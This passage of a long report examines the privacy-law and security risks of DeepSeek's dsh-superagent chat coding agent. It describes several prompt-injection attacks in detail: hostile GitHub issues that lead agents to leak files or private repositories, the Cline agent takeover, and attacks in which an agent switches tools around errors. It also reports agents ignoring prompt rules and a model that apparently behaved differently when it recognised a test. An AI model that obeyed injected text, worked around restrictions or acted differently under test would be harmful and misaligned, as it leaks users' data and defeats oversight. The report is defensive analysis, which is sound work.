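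*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case at the European Court of Human Rights (not an EU court), also concerned workplace messages. A company had recorded an engineer's conversations on Yahoo Messenger and dismissed him for using the account privately. The Grand Chamber found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his private life. The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the company had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Although dsh-superagent is not meant to read messages to check on employees, as this company did, employers using it would face the same questions about notice and alternatives.

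After a team installs the agent, the employer could also start using the chat records for a new purpose, such as finding out who complains most, who answers at midnight and whose code causes the most faults. Under the GDPR, an employer that collected messages to find bugs can't freely reuse them to judge performance. The EU's AI Act treats systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, which brings further duties. In Germany, the works council (the body that represents employees) has a say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance, even if the employer does not intend to use them for that.

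In China, the main rules come from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. It lets employers process personal information without consent if they need it to manage staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. Finding bugs in conversations does not obviously count as managing staff, so an employer might need consent or another legal basis. If the employer relies on workplace rules, the Labour Contract Law requires it to discuss with staff any rules that directly affect their interests, and to publish those rules.

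The Chinese law also requires notice of the purpose, the kinds of information and the retention period. An employer may normally keep personal information only for the shortest time it needs. The equivalent European notice must also state a retention period or explain how the employer sets one. A team that has not decided how long to keep the agent's logs would struggle to write either notice.

Sending the text abroad brings further requirements. As of 2025, the EU had not recognized China's data protection as adequate, so a European company that sends staff messages to a provider in China normally needs special contract terms and an assessment of whether they would work in practice. If a Chinese company sends messages to an American provider, Chinese law may require a standard contract, a certification or an official security assessment, as well as separate consent where consent is the legal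 basis. Chinese rules from March 2024 exempt many smaller transfers from the contract, certification and assessment requirements, but not from the duty to inform people.

These laws protect personal information, but a company may care just as much about protecting unreleased products, prices or a customer's secrets. A transfer that is legal under data protection law can still break a confidentiality agreement with that customer. Moving the model to a provider in another country would not prevent the breach if the agreement forbids sharing the material with any outsider.

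### Regulators' decisions on DeepSeek

Regulators have acted against DeepSeek's own services, mainly its chatbot app. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred personal data to China.

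South Korea's regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from local app stores in February 2025. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, without proper consent. DeepSeek stopped sending them and changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April 2025. A team in Italy or Germany should still check the status of the cases there before relying on DeepSeek's service.

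These decisions matter to a team that sends chat text to DeepSeek, either through its models or through the session-log upload, but none of them prohibits running dsh-superagent. A team that uses another provider and keeps the upload off needs to study that provider's practices instead.

### The case for the design

This design is a fairly good one for a team that wants an agent in its chats. The first filter is ordinary code on the host, so a team that runs the host itself can discard most messages before they reach any outside model. A cloud assistant usually receives the conversation on its maker's servers first, and the customer has to trust the filters there. DeepSeek built the two stages to save time and money, but making fewer model calls also reduces the amount of text that leaves the machine.

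A team can also run the model on its own servers. This is easier for the Router, which reads the most chat but can often use a lighter model that needs less expensive hardware. A company could keep the Router in-house and pay an outside provider for the Workers. It would then have to watch what the Router puts into each task and which chat threads the Workers subscribe to.

The code is also open to inspection. ScarletKc could examine the upload by reading code already on users' machines, and Shiguredo could change the default in its own copy. But many users did not know about the upload even though DeepSeek had already documented it. Open code helps most when someone on the team reads it initially and after each update.

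Finally, the team chooses which chats the agent reads. The shop's developers could create a chat called "order bugs", connect the agent only to that chat and pin a notice there listing what the agent reads, which company runs the model and when the team deletes the logs. People who post there would expect someone to act on what they write. The agent would miss complaints in other chats, but anyone who saw one could repost it in the bug chat without the customer's name.

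## Hostile instructions hidden in messages and documents

When a colleague reposts a customer's complaint in the "order bugs" chat, they give the agent text that an outsider wrote, which could include instructions for an AI. Pogorelec reports that DeepSeek's main safeguard is to have the host enforce the team's lists and rules, so nothing in that text can widen the agent's permissions. The text can still affect how the agent uses the permissions it already has.

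### Why enforcement in code is stronger

Telling the model to accept requests only from Anna and Ben would not reliably give the same protection. The model would receive this instruction, the new message and some earlier conversation as one sequence of text, and would have to work out which parts to obey. Suppose a stranger writes that Anna is on holiday and has asked him to stand in for her. The model might reject this claim, but a more convincing story might work. AI companies train their models to give a developer's instructions priority over text from elsewhere, which makes such tricks fail more often but does not rule them out.

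The host doesn't need to judge the stranger's story, because it checks his account identifier against the list. GitHub and Feishu deliver that identifier in a separate field, which the author of a message can't edit. The stranger's account isn't on the list, so his request fails every time. alokrm's *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* applies this principle to every action an agent proposes. The record of what a task permits should come from software the team controls, never from a document the model has retrieved or a plan it has written.

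The guarantee depends on the host's code being correct. The prototype mishandled late notifications and so dropped valid requests, which is annoying but safe. The opposite mistake would let invalid requests through.

The guarantee would also fail if the agent could edit the lists. A Worker runs commands on the machine. If its system user can write to the file listing allowed users, an outsider could trick the Worker into adding a name. It is unclear where the prototype keeps its lists and whether it protects them from its own Workers. An administrator can test whether they are protected by logging in as the agent's system user and trying to change them.

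### A genuine request with a hostile bug report

Suppose the shop's repository is public and a stranger opens an issue about the order totals. The bug is real, and the steps to reproduce it work. Further down, inside what looks like a pasted log, the stranger asks any AI reading the issue to copy a settings file into its pull request. A developer on the list reads the first few lines, recognizes the bug and asks the agent to fix it.

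The table follows the request from there. "Code" includes the host, the operating system and GitHub.

| Step | What code can check | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a fix | Whether her account is on the list (it is) | Nothing |
| The Worker reads the issue | Who wrote it | Whether to treat the passage as information or as an instruction |
| The Worker opens the settings file | Whether its system user may read the file | Whether a fix for the totals requires it |
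| The Worker copies the file into its change | Whether the text contains a recognizable type of access key | Whether the copy belongs there |
| The Worker opens a pull request | Whether its GitHub account may do so (it may) | Whether the contents are fit to publish |

The attack can succeed without breaking any rule on the lists. The stranger never gained the right to assign work, and the Worker used only permissions it already had, so the safeguard Pogorelec describes held. Requiring a human to merge pull requests doesn't prevent the leak either, because anyone can read a pull request in a public repository as soon as it opens. GitHub blocks many known types of access key from reaching public repositories, but it can't recognize every password, let alone a customer list.

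Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to write some of its output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The remedy was fairly clear, because the file name was a separate input that a program could check against the user's own rights. A GitHub issue has no such separate input, because the Worker receives the description of the fault and the hostile passage in the same paragraphs.

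Telling the Worker to ignore all instructions in bug reports wouldn't solve this, because good bug reports are full of instructions that a developer should follow, such as which version to install, which command to run and which items to put in the basket. A stranger can also make a harmful instruction look entirely relevant. If the report blames the wrong totals on a discount check and recommends removing it, the Worker has to know the code well enough to see that the suggestion is bad. In this version of the attack, no file leaves the machine, and the result is an ordinary-looking pull request with a security flaw.

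### Comments that arrive while a Worker is running

The Worker keeps receiving text after it has read the issue, because later events in the thread go straight to it. According to 雷峰网, both the design and the public code work this way. Its test, first published on 11 November 2026, used the only version of the code available that day.

Bypassing the Router removes one chance to catch an odd comment, such as one about discounts under a task about rounding. The loss is probably small, because the Router is also a model, often a lighter one, and an attacker could mislead it too. Whether the host filters comments before delivering them matters more. According to 李's summary of the design, the host directly delivers only events that have passed its filter.

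By default, the host in the public prototype records an unlisted person's comment but does not accept it as a request. It is unclear whether the comment's text still reaches the Worker, because accounts of the prototype describe only the refusal.

A stranger's comment may still reach the model even if the host withholds it. DeepSeek's design attaches neighbouring comments to a code review comment so that the model can understand it. If an allowed developer replies below a stranger's comment, the model might receive the stranger's comment along with the reply. The Worker could also download the whole discussion from GitHub to see what reviewers think of its change, since the list of people who may request work doesn't restrict what the Worker reads with its own tools.

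A team can test this harmlessly. Someone who is not on the list posts a comment containing a made-up word on a pull request that a Worker is still handling. A colleague then searches the Worker's session log for the word. If the word is missing, an allowed user can reply to the comment, and the colleague can search again.

If a hostile comment did change the Worker's course, people might not notice until they saw the finished pull request. When 雷峰网's tester intervened in the middle of tasks, the agent adapted to the changes but did not reply or ask questions.

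The Router may be more exposed than the Workers. The design lets it observe all events, and the public code also gives it Bash. This extra tool matters a great deal for prompt injection, because a hidden instruction could lead the Router to run commands. 雷峰网 did not consider the tool much of a problem, although it found obvious gaps in the prototype's security and permission control overall.

If the prototype uses the Router to assess unaddressed messages, a stranger's text could reach a model with command-line access even in the default mode, without the host accepting a request. It is unclear whether the prototype disables Bash, the command-line tool, during the assessment. DeepSeek's article suggests that the Router could work without Bash, so a team has good reason to try removing the tool.

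### Attacks on other coding agents

In May 2025, the Swiss security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack very similar to the one on the shop. A user had connected an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to GitHub, where the user had one public repository and several private ones. The researchers placed hostile instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and published details from them in a public pull request.

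Invariant showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it would succeed. The company argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching its connector, because the assistant had only used access that the user had given it. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session and monitoring its use of tools. dsh-superagent already works on a single repository, which would prevent this leak if the agent's GitHub account had no access to other repositories.

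An incident at Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant, caused damage. Cline had set up an AI agent to sort new issues in its public repository. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take control of the agent by putting hostile text in an issue's title. The attacker could then tamper with storage that the agent shared with Cline's release system and obtain the credentials for publishing new versions.

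Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day but revoked the wrong credential when it tried to replace the exposed ones. On 17 February, someone used an exposed credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. It installed another AI agent on their computers without their permission. Cline has since moved to short-lived publishing credentials.

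This incident is good evidence that dsh-superagent's lists are useful. Under the default settings, a stranger's issue would not start a Worker, so an attacker would need help from an allowed user or a weakness in the assessment step. A team that opened a public repository's issues to everyone could lose that protection and have a setup much like Cline's.

A disclosure from August 2026 shows why looking for suspicious instructions isn't enough. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) describes an attack by the researcher wunderwuzzi on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user only asked for a summary of a website. The site returned an error to the agent's usual page-reading tool, so the agent switched to a less restricted tool without being told to. It declined to run a program that the site supplied, but a few steps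 later it ran other code that the attacker controlled.

wunderwuzzi reported success in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts, and the researcher veganmosfet reported 60 per cent for a related technique against the model Claude Opus 5. As fatherlinux points out, every step looks reasonable in isolation, and the underlying weakness is that agents try to work around errors. A bug report can easily link to a page or an archive. Checking the report itself for commands aimed at an AI would then find nothing. A more reliable fix would be for the host to block all of the agent's tools from an address once one of them has refused it.

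These attacks are becoming more common outside laboratories. The security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect prompt injections in May 2026 as in March, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), and they approached 1 per cent of the prompts it observed. Better detection may account for part of the rise, and the detected attempts may not have succeeded.

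### How often DeepSeek's models follow injected instructions

Three tests bear on the models or the framework behind dsh-superagent, but none of them measured the prototype itself.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and placed malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing e-mails, ran malware or gave away login details. However, R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and is several generations behind the models a team would use now.

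More recently, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released in October 2026, could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports the finding but gives no rate. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so its everyday behaviour may differ. The finding matters here because 雷峰网 used V4.1-Flash for its Router, whose task is about as long as an agent's task can be.

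Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) is the test closest to dsh-superagent because it examined the framework the prototype runs on. The lab carried out 14,560 runs, varying the wording of the attack, the type of content that carried it, the add-on skills and the tools available. One style of attack makes the agent's assigned task look finished, so that the attacker's instruction appears to be the next task. It succeeded in 17.0 per cent of runs when the carrier was text. The lab concluded that the risk does not come from a single entry point. Because the 17.0 per cent figure covers only one attack style and one type of carrier, it is not an average for the framework, and a different model could raise or lower it.

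A 17 per cent success rate is low enough for a team to use the agent for weeks without seeing a problem, but far too high for a security barrier. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.83ⁿ, or about 61 per cent for five attempts and 84 per cent for ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will probably fail again against the same model. However, an attacker loses little by failing and can change the wording.

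The lists of allowed users and opened scopes reduce *n*, the number of attempts that reach a Worker. Under the default settings, a stranger can post a hundred hostile issues, but a Worker should read only those that an allowed user asks it to fix and those it comes across during other work. A team can also lower the success rate of each attempt by choosing a more resistant model.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

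The host can identify who wrote each message, so it could mark text from outsiders before a model reads it. In 2024, Microsoft researchers tested several ways of doing this, which they called "spotlighting". One method inserts a special character between the words of a document. In their experiments, marking cut the success rate of attacks from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent.

Those attacks were not designed to defeat the marking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tailored attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Marking takes little effort and stops careless attackers, so it's worth having, but a team shouldn't give an agent more access because of it.

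The marks can also disappear as text moves through a system. 虎嗅网's *“中转站6TB”泄露* (2026) summarizes two papers on this from September 2026. One describes how software can wrap text from a low-trust source in a message type the model trusts more. The other describes how permission labels can get lost or become looser where components join.

dsh-superagent's two layers seem vulnerable to both problems. If the Router reads a stranger's report and summarizes it in a task for a Worker, the stranger's suggestion to remove the discount check may arrive as part of the Router's own instructions. The same could happen in reverse when a Worker reports its conclusions to the Router. Passing on the original text as a labelled quotation would be safer than a summary, although it would use more tokens.

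A stricter method keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented a system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. One model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. With its security guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

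That is a small drawback for tasks such as booking a meeting from an e-mail, where the steps are clear from the start. It is a bigger problem for bug fixing, because the plan depends on what the bug report contains and what the Worker finds in the code. A planner that couldn't read either would have little information to work with.

### Limiting tools and data

The model may sometimes follow a hostile instruction, so the most dependable defence is to limit the harm it can do when that happens. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A Worker that fixes publicly reported bugs has to read untrusted text, but the team can keep private data off the machine or restrict where the Worker can send data.

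For the shop, this could mean a test database with invented customers and a settings file without real passwords. If the Worker publishes that file, that does little harm. For services that the Worker has to use, 虎嗅网 recommends giving the model a temporary reference in place of the password. A separate tool exchanges the reference for the real password when it makes the connection, so the password never enters the model's context and the model can't leak it. The model could still misuse the service, so the reference should also be short-lived and grant few permissions.

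Code can check the Worker's actions as well as its access. alokrm recommends tying each permission to the person who asked, the task, the target and the destination of any data. The agent should act with that person's rights, since a shared agent account may have broader ones. A request to fix the totals might then allow the agent to change the ordering code and connect only to the site that supplies its software packages. The host would block any other action, whatever led the model to propose it.

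Hostile instructions don't always arrive in a message. Some teams buy access to models through relays, third-party services that pass requests to the model's provider. A preprint from April 2026, which 虎嗅网 also describes, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones and found that some inserted malicious code into the responses. The host's lists of users wouldn't prevent this, but checking the resulting action might.

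The limits make the agent less useful. A Worker without internet access can't read a linked page or install a new package, and without real customer data it can't reproduce some bugs. A team could give the agent more access for its own developers' reports than for reports from outsiders. It is unclear whether the public prototype supports different limits for different tasks. If it doesn't, a team could run a separate, more restricted installation for work that involves outsiders' text.

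### Asking people to approve actions

A person who approves each command might catch an attack that has got past the model. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players did best with obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the machine, missing 11.7 per cent of them.

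Being stricter alone doesn't solve the problem. Of the players, 35.2 per cent caught every threat, but only 20.8 per cent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About 7 per cent approved everything.

About 34 per cent of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew it was a test. At work, a developer might approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a bad one, and would probably pay less attention. But she would know her own project, and she usually wouldn't be timed.

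Even an unreliable human reviewer makes these attacks less likely to succeed. If a model follows a hostile instruction 17 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses a third of the resulting commands, the attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two failures are independent, while an attacker can choose actions that look reasonable to both the model and the reviewer.

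An agent may also do something different from what a person approved. In an April 2025 demonstration that SmarterArticles describes, Invariant Labs connected an assistant to WhatsApp and to a second tool, presented as a source of daily random facts. The second tool later changed its own description to include instructions to send the user's message history to an attacker. The assistant used the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so no new tool needed approval. alokrm advises tying an approval to the exact operation that will run, including its destination.

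dsh-superagent's Workers don't ask for approval, and frequent requests would also use up the attention that the system is meant to save. Approval makes more sense for a few rare and serious actions, such as reading files outside the working directory or connecting to an unfamiliar address. A developer who sees one such request a week can think it over. The shop's developer would have had a good chance of stopping the leak if the agent had asked her why a rounding bug required the settings file.

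## What the agent may change and who merges it

dsh-superagent's Workers don't ask for approval, so the harm a bad decision can do depends on what a Worker can reach while it works and on what must happen before its change enters the project's main code.

### The Worker's tools and files

In DeepSeek's design, as 李 summarizes it, a Worker has a full set of tools and can start subagents without involving the Router. The most important tools for fixing bugs are a file editor and a shell, which runs commands. DeepSeek Harness also has a "minimal" mode with only these two tools, meant for comparing models in a simple environment. This mode adds little security, because a shell can do nearly everything the missing tools could, including downloading programs and sending files elsewhere.

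Each task has its own working directory, so Workers don't overwrite one another's edits. The sandbox, the software that restricts what a program can reach, determines whether a Worker can go outside its directory.

The default mode in DeepSeek Harness is "workspace-write". *DeepSeek Harness* (Hanks, 2026), an installation guide from a company with its own coding agent, reports that the project's implementation notes describe this mode as a limit on changes to files. A session can change files in its workspace and in temporary folders without asking. The mode does not limit which files the agent reads, which network addresses it contacts or which other running programs it can see. DeepSeek's introduction to the framework lists sandboxes among the swappable plugins but doesn't describe the default limits, so this account depends on Hanks's reading of the notes.

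Hanks checked the repository on 18 August 2026, more than two months before DeepSeek released dsh-superagent, so the framework's defaults may have changed since. Hanks's guide says session telemetry was off by default, but voluntas reported in October that the framework uploaded session logs by default with DeepSeek's model service.

If the limits are as Hanks describes, a Worker fixing the shop's order totals can't overwrite another project on the machine. But it can read that project's passwords, if its system user has access to them, and send them out over the network. Its ability to see other programs may also expose access keys, which developers often keep in environment variables. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment variables of other programs that the same user runs. 雷峰网 set up one ordinary system user for the agent in its test. If the host and the Workers share such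 a user, a Worker might be able to read the host's keys, including the one for Feishu.

It is also unclear whether the file limit applies to dsh-superagent at all. Hanks says DeepSeek Harness asks a person for approval when an operation needs more access than the mode allows, but Antipov reports that the prototype's Workers run commands without separate confirmation. The prototype might refuse operations that need more access, or give Workers that access from the start. A team can find out by asking the agent to create an empty file in its system user's home folder. If the file appears, a container or virtual machine would give much better protection than the framework's settings.

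### The agent's GitHub account

A Worker makes its most important change on GitHub, where a limit on local files has no effect. It pushes its commits (saved sets of changes) to a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, and opens a pull request from that branch. Its other permissions on GitHub depend on its account's role and on its token, the key that lets a program act as that account.

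雷峰网 sensibly registered a separate GitHub account for the agent. If the agent used a developer's token, the project's history would mix the developer's work with the agent's. If the developer were an administrator, the agent could also change the repository's settings.

A normal token lets the agent force-push, which replaces a branch's history on GitHub, and the agent did this during the test. The tester changed a request by commenting on the pull request, and the agent treated the comment as a code review. Following one of the prototype's rules, it then rewrote its commits to credit the tester as co-author, which required a force push. This did no harm, because the branch held only the agent's own commits and the agent used a safer form of the command that won't overwrite newer work by others. But an account with write access can force-push to any branch that isn't protected on GitHub,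 including the main one.

### The Delivery requirements prompt

A person can merge a pull request manually once it is ready, or turn on auto-merge earlier. With auto-merge, GitHub merges the change as soon as the required reviews and tests are complete (GitHub, *Automatically merging a pull request*).

The "Delivery requirements" prompt controls auto-merge in dsh-superagent. Pogorelec reports that the host adds no merge logic of its own. GitHub records the account that turned on auto-merge as the one that merged the change, so by default the agent doesn't turn it on from its own account. People merge the changes unless the prompt specifies another account to do it.

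This default is meant to keep attribution accurate. Suppose a Worker turned on auto-merge on Monday and a developer approved the change on Tuesday. The project's history would credit the merge to the agent, although the developer's approval let the change in. Months later, a colleague investigating wrong totals might not realize that a person had approved the change. Whoever enables auto-merge also has some control over the record, because GitHub lets them write the merge commit's message and, in many cases, choose its author e-mail address.

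The default also improves safety as a side effect, because someone has to decide to merge. But it depends on the model following an instruction not to auto-merge, and when a Worker finishes a fix, the model has a token that may be able to merge. If the model misunderstands the instruction, or a hostile bug report leads it to ignore the instruction, nothing in dsh-superagent stops the merge. By contrast, when a stranger asks for work, the host checks the account against a list, so no argument can change the result.

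雷峰网's test provides a little evidence that the agent doesn't always follow its prompts. Under the prototype's prompt, subjective feedback about appearance does not authorize the agent to choose a visual format, and the agent should stop if the direction is unsettled. The tester therefore expected it to respond to a deliberately vague request with a question, but it asked none. One case can't establish a failure rate, and a rule about vague requests takes more judgement to apply than "do not turn on auto-merge". Still, putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

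There is a reasonable case for leaving merge logic out of the host. A Worker with a shell and a token can send commands straight to GitHub, so it could easily bypass a check in the host unless the host withheld the token from the Worker. GitHub carries out every merge and can refuse one no matter which program requests it. The prompt is then convenient for preferences that are hard to express as settings, such as merging documentation fixes quickly but leaving anything about payments to people.

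Turning off auto-merge also doesn't prevent merging. *Enable pull request automerge action*, the documentation for a third-party tool, explains that auto-merge works only if the target branch has at least one requirement the pull request hasn't met. On a branch with no requirements, an account with write access can merge the change without auto-merge.

### One faulty change under two configurations

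Suppose the shop rounds only the final total of an order, but a Worker tries to fix the totals by rounding each item's discounted price first. Ten different items at 99 cents each, with a 10 per cent discount, should cost $8.91. The Worker's version rounds each price from 89.1 cents to 89 and charges $8.90. The tests still pass because they all use orders with one item.

The team could leave the Delivery requirements prompt as it is, or name a merging account, here called "shop-merge", and give the agent a way to use it. What happens to the faulty change then depends on GitHub's rules for the main branch. The outcomes below follow from the reported behaviour of the prompt and auto-merge, and assume the Worker obeys the prompt.

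| Requirements on the main branch | Default prompt | Prompt names shop-merge |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits until a person merges it | shop-merge can merge it immediately |
| Tests must pass | Waits until a person merges it | Merges when the tests pass, even if nobody has read it |
| Tests must pass and a person must approve | Waits for an approval, and then for a person to merge it | Merges as soon as a person approves |

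With the default prompt, a developer has a chance to ask what happens to an order with several items. She might miss the problem, but the history records that she merged the change. With shop-merge and no required review, the wrong rounding could be in the main code within minutes. The history would list an account that had not evaluated the change, and the team would have to look up who wrote the prompt and who asked for the fix. Naming a colleague's personal account would be worse, because the history would list a person who may never have seen the change.

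Required approval makes the two configurations much more alike. The remaining difference is that under shop-merge, a change merges as soon as a reviewer approves it. A reviewer who wants to delay the merge until after the weekend has to withhold her approval or turn off auto-merge.

Stopping the agent late is also riskier if its account can merge. In 雷峰网's test, the agent stopped within 35 seconds when the tester called it off mid-task. On another occasion, when the order came after the agent had delivered its change, it closed the task but left the pull request open and sent no reply. Under the default prompt, an open pull request just waits to be merged. But if shop-merge had already turned on auto-merge, the change could still be merged after the developer thought she had cancelled it, unless she also closed the pull request.

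### Controls that GitHub enforces

GitHub enforces its rules regardless of the prompt, but most of them have exceptions that a team can leave in place by accident. The details here describe GitHub as of 2025.

**Token permissions.** A team can limit a token to one repository and certain permissions, but the token can't separate proposing a change from merging it, because pushing a branch and merging a pull request both require write access to the repository's contents. *Enable pull request automerge action* lists that permission and write access to pull requests for turning on auto-merge. To keep the agent from merging, a team could have it work in a fork, its own copy of the repository, and propose changes from there without write access to the original. Published accounts of the prototype don't mention support for this.

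A narrow token is still worthwhile. Without the administration permission, the agent can't remove a branch's rules, and without the workflow permission, it can't edit the files that set which tests GitHub runs. GitHub's older "classic" tokens are much broader, since one with full repository access covers every repository the account can reach. But a narrow token provides little protection if a developer has left her own GitHub login on the same machine.

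**Protected branches.** A team can require that changes reach the main branch only through pull requests and can forbid force pushes to it. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the team extends the rules to them, so the agent's account should never be an administrator. Teams also forget to protect other branches. A rule for "main" doesn't cover a release branch, even if the shop installs its software from there. In private repositories, protected branches require a paid plan.

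A maintainer can turn off auto-merge for the whole repository, but this doesn't prevent ordinary merging. According to GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*, GitHub also turns off auto-merge for a pull request if someone without write access pushes changes to it. This safeguard doesn't apply to an agent whose account has write access.

**Required reviews.** GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own pull request, and it counts approvals only from accounts with write access. A Worker that can use both the agent's account and the merging account, shop-merge, can get around this by opening a pull request with one and approving it with the other. The team can prevent this for chosen files by listing only people as code owners and having GitHub require a code owner's approval.

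Unless the team sets GitHub to dismiss old approvals when the code changes, an approval also carries over to the new version. A developer can approve a correct fix, and the Worker can then push a faulty one in response to a later comment. This is a particular risk with dsh-superagent because a Worker keeps receiving comments after it opens the pull request. Reviewing the code again takes some time, but reviewers will sometimes find that the second version is worse.

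**Required checks** are usually automatic tests, and their quality depends on who writes them. All five pull requests in 雷峰网's test changed a test file as well as the faulty file. This is normal when fixing a bug, but it means a Worker can base its test on the same misunderstanding as its fix. For example, a Worker that mistakenly rounds each item would write a test that expects $8.90. The tester kept the acceptance tests outside the repository, where the Workers couldn't read or edit them, and a team could do the same with tests of its most important rules.

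A check can also pass without running. GitHub treats a skipped job as a success in some cases, and an account with write access may be able to report a check as passed. To stop the agent's account from reporting a required check's result, the team can specify which app must report it.

For most teams, the best arrangement is to protect the main branch, require one approval from a human code owner, give the agent an account without administrator rights, and limit its token to one repository. The Delivery requirements prompt can then fail without a change reaching the main code.

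### Whether the requester should approve the change

GitHub does not let developers approve their own pull requests, so when a developer writes a fix herself, a required review must involve a second person. If she asks dsh-superagent for the fix, the agent's account is the author, so the ban does not prevent her from approving it and meeting the review requirement without a second person.

She is in some ways the best reviewer, because she already knows what was wrong and can check whether the new totals match what she expected. Requiring a colleague's approval also uses some of the human attention that dsh-superagent is meant to save.

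However, she may share the agent's mistake. If she wrote "round each price properly" in her request, she is unlikely to object when the Worker does that. Security is a stronger reason to require a second person's approval. A thief with one allowed user's GitHub account could ask the agent for a harmful change and then approve it. If someone else must approve the change, the thief also has to take over a second account or deceive a colleague.

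GitHub chose the stricter rule for its own Copilot coding agent in 2025. If a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count. No published account describes a similar rule in dsh-superagent. A team could use the co-author credits to build one, with an automatic check that rejects approval from anyone credited on the commits. But the Worker writes those credits, so it would be better to check the host's record of who made the request.

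A two-person rule is impossible for a developer working alone and excessive for a spelling correction. The shop could let requesters approve most changes and require a second person only for payment code, access rules and the files that control testing. If a support worker without write access made the request, GitHub wouldn't count her approval, but she would be a good person to ask whether the totals now look right.

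### What reviewers catch

Reviewers catch problems that tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organization METR asked four open-source maintainers to review changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, for reasons including poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

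Developers using an agent in their normal work were less critical. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of them, compared with 91.0 per cent of similar pull requests written by people. About 55 per cent of the merged Claude Code pull requests were accepted without further changes. These figures don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed, because a merged change may contain faults that nobody noticed.

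Researchers have to plant faults to measure what reviewers miss. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 developers code with a security flaw to review. Asking reviewers to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find the flaw, and adding a checklist brought no significant further benefit. The experiment predates today's agents, but a team can easily apply its lesson by telling reviewers what to look for, such as orders with several items, instead of asking whether the change looks good.

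Volume makes careful review harder. 雷峰网's agent had its five pull requests ready within four minutes of the last request, and the model calls for the whole test cost 3.99 yuan (well under a dollar). If a careful review takes ten minutes, one person needs 50 minutes to check those five changes. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98 per cent more pull requests, while review time rose by 91 per cent. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference.

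More changes can mean more faults in the main code even if the agent writes better code than people do. If a team receives *N* pull requests, a share *q* of them is faulty and reviewers catch a share *c* of the faulty ones, then *Nq*(1 − *c*) faulty changes get through. Suppose a team used to handle 10 pull requests a week, with 10 per cent faulty and reviewers catching 60 per cent of those. On average, 0.4 faulty changes got through each week. With an agent, the team has 50 pull requests a week and 5 per cent are faulty, but hurried reviewers catch 30 per cent of those, so 1.75 get through, more than four times as many. The reviewers would have to catch 84 per cent to return to the old level.

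These numbers are invented, and a good agent could also add tests that catch faults before review. Still, a team should probably match the agent's workload to what its reviewers can handle. It could leave the agent in its default mode while reviews are piling up, so that new work starts only when someone asks for it. It could also ask for small changes like the ones in 雷峰网's test, which a reviewer can read properly in a few minutes.

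## How news outlets described the risks

Most news stories about dsh-superagent appeared on 1 and 2 November 2026, soon after the release. Journalists relied mainly on what DeepSeek had published: a design article on WeChat and a set of GitHub documents, including a user manual, a statement of the project's philosophy and a description of how tasks run. How risky the agent seems in a story depends a good deal on which of these sources the writer used.

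### Whether the agent waits for a request

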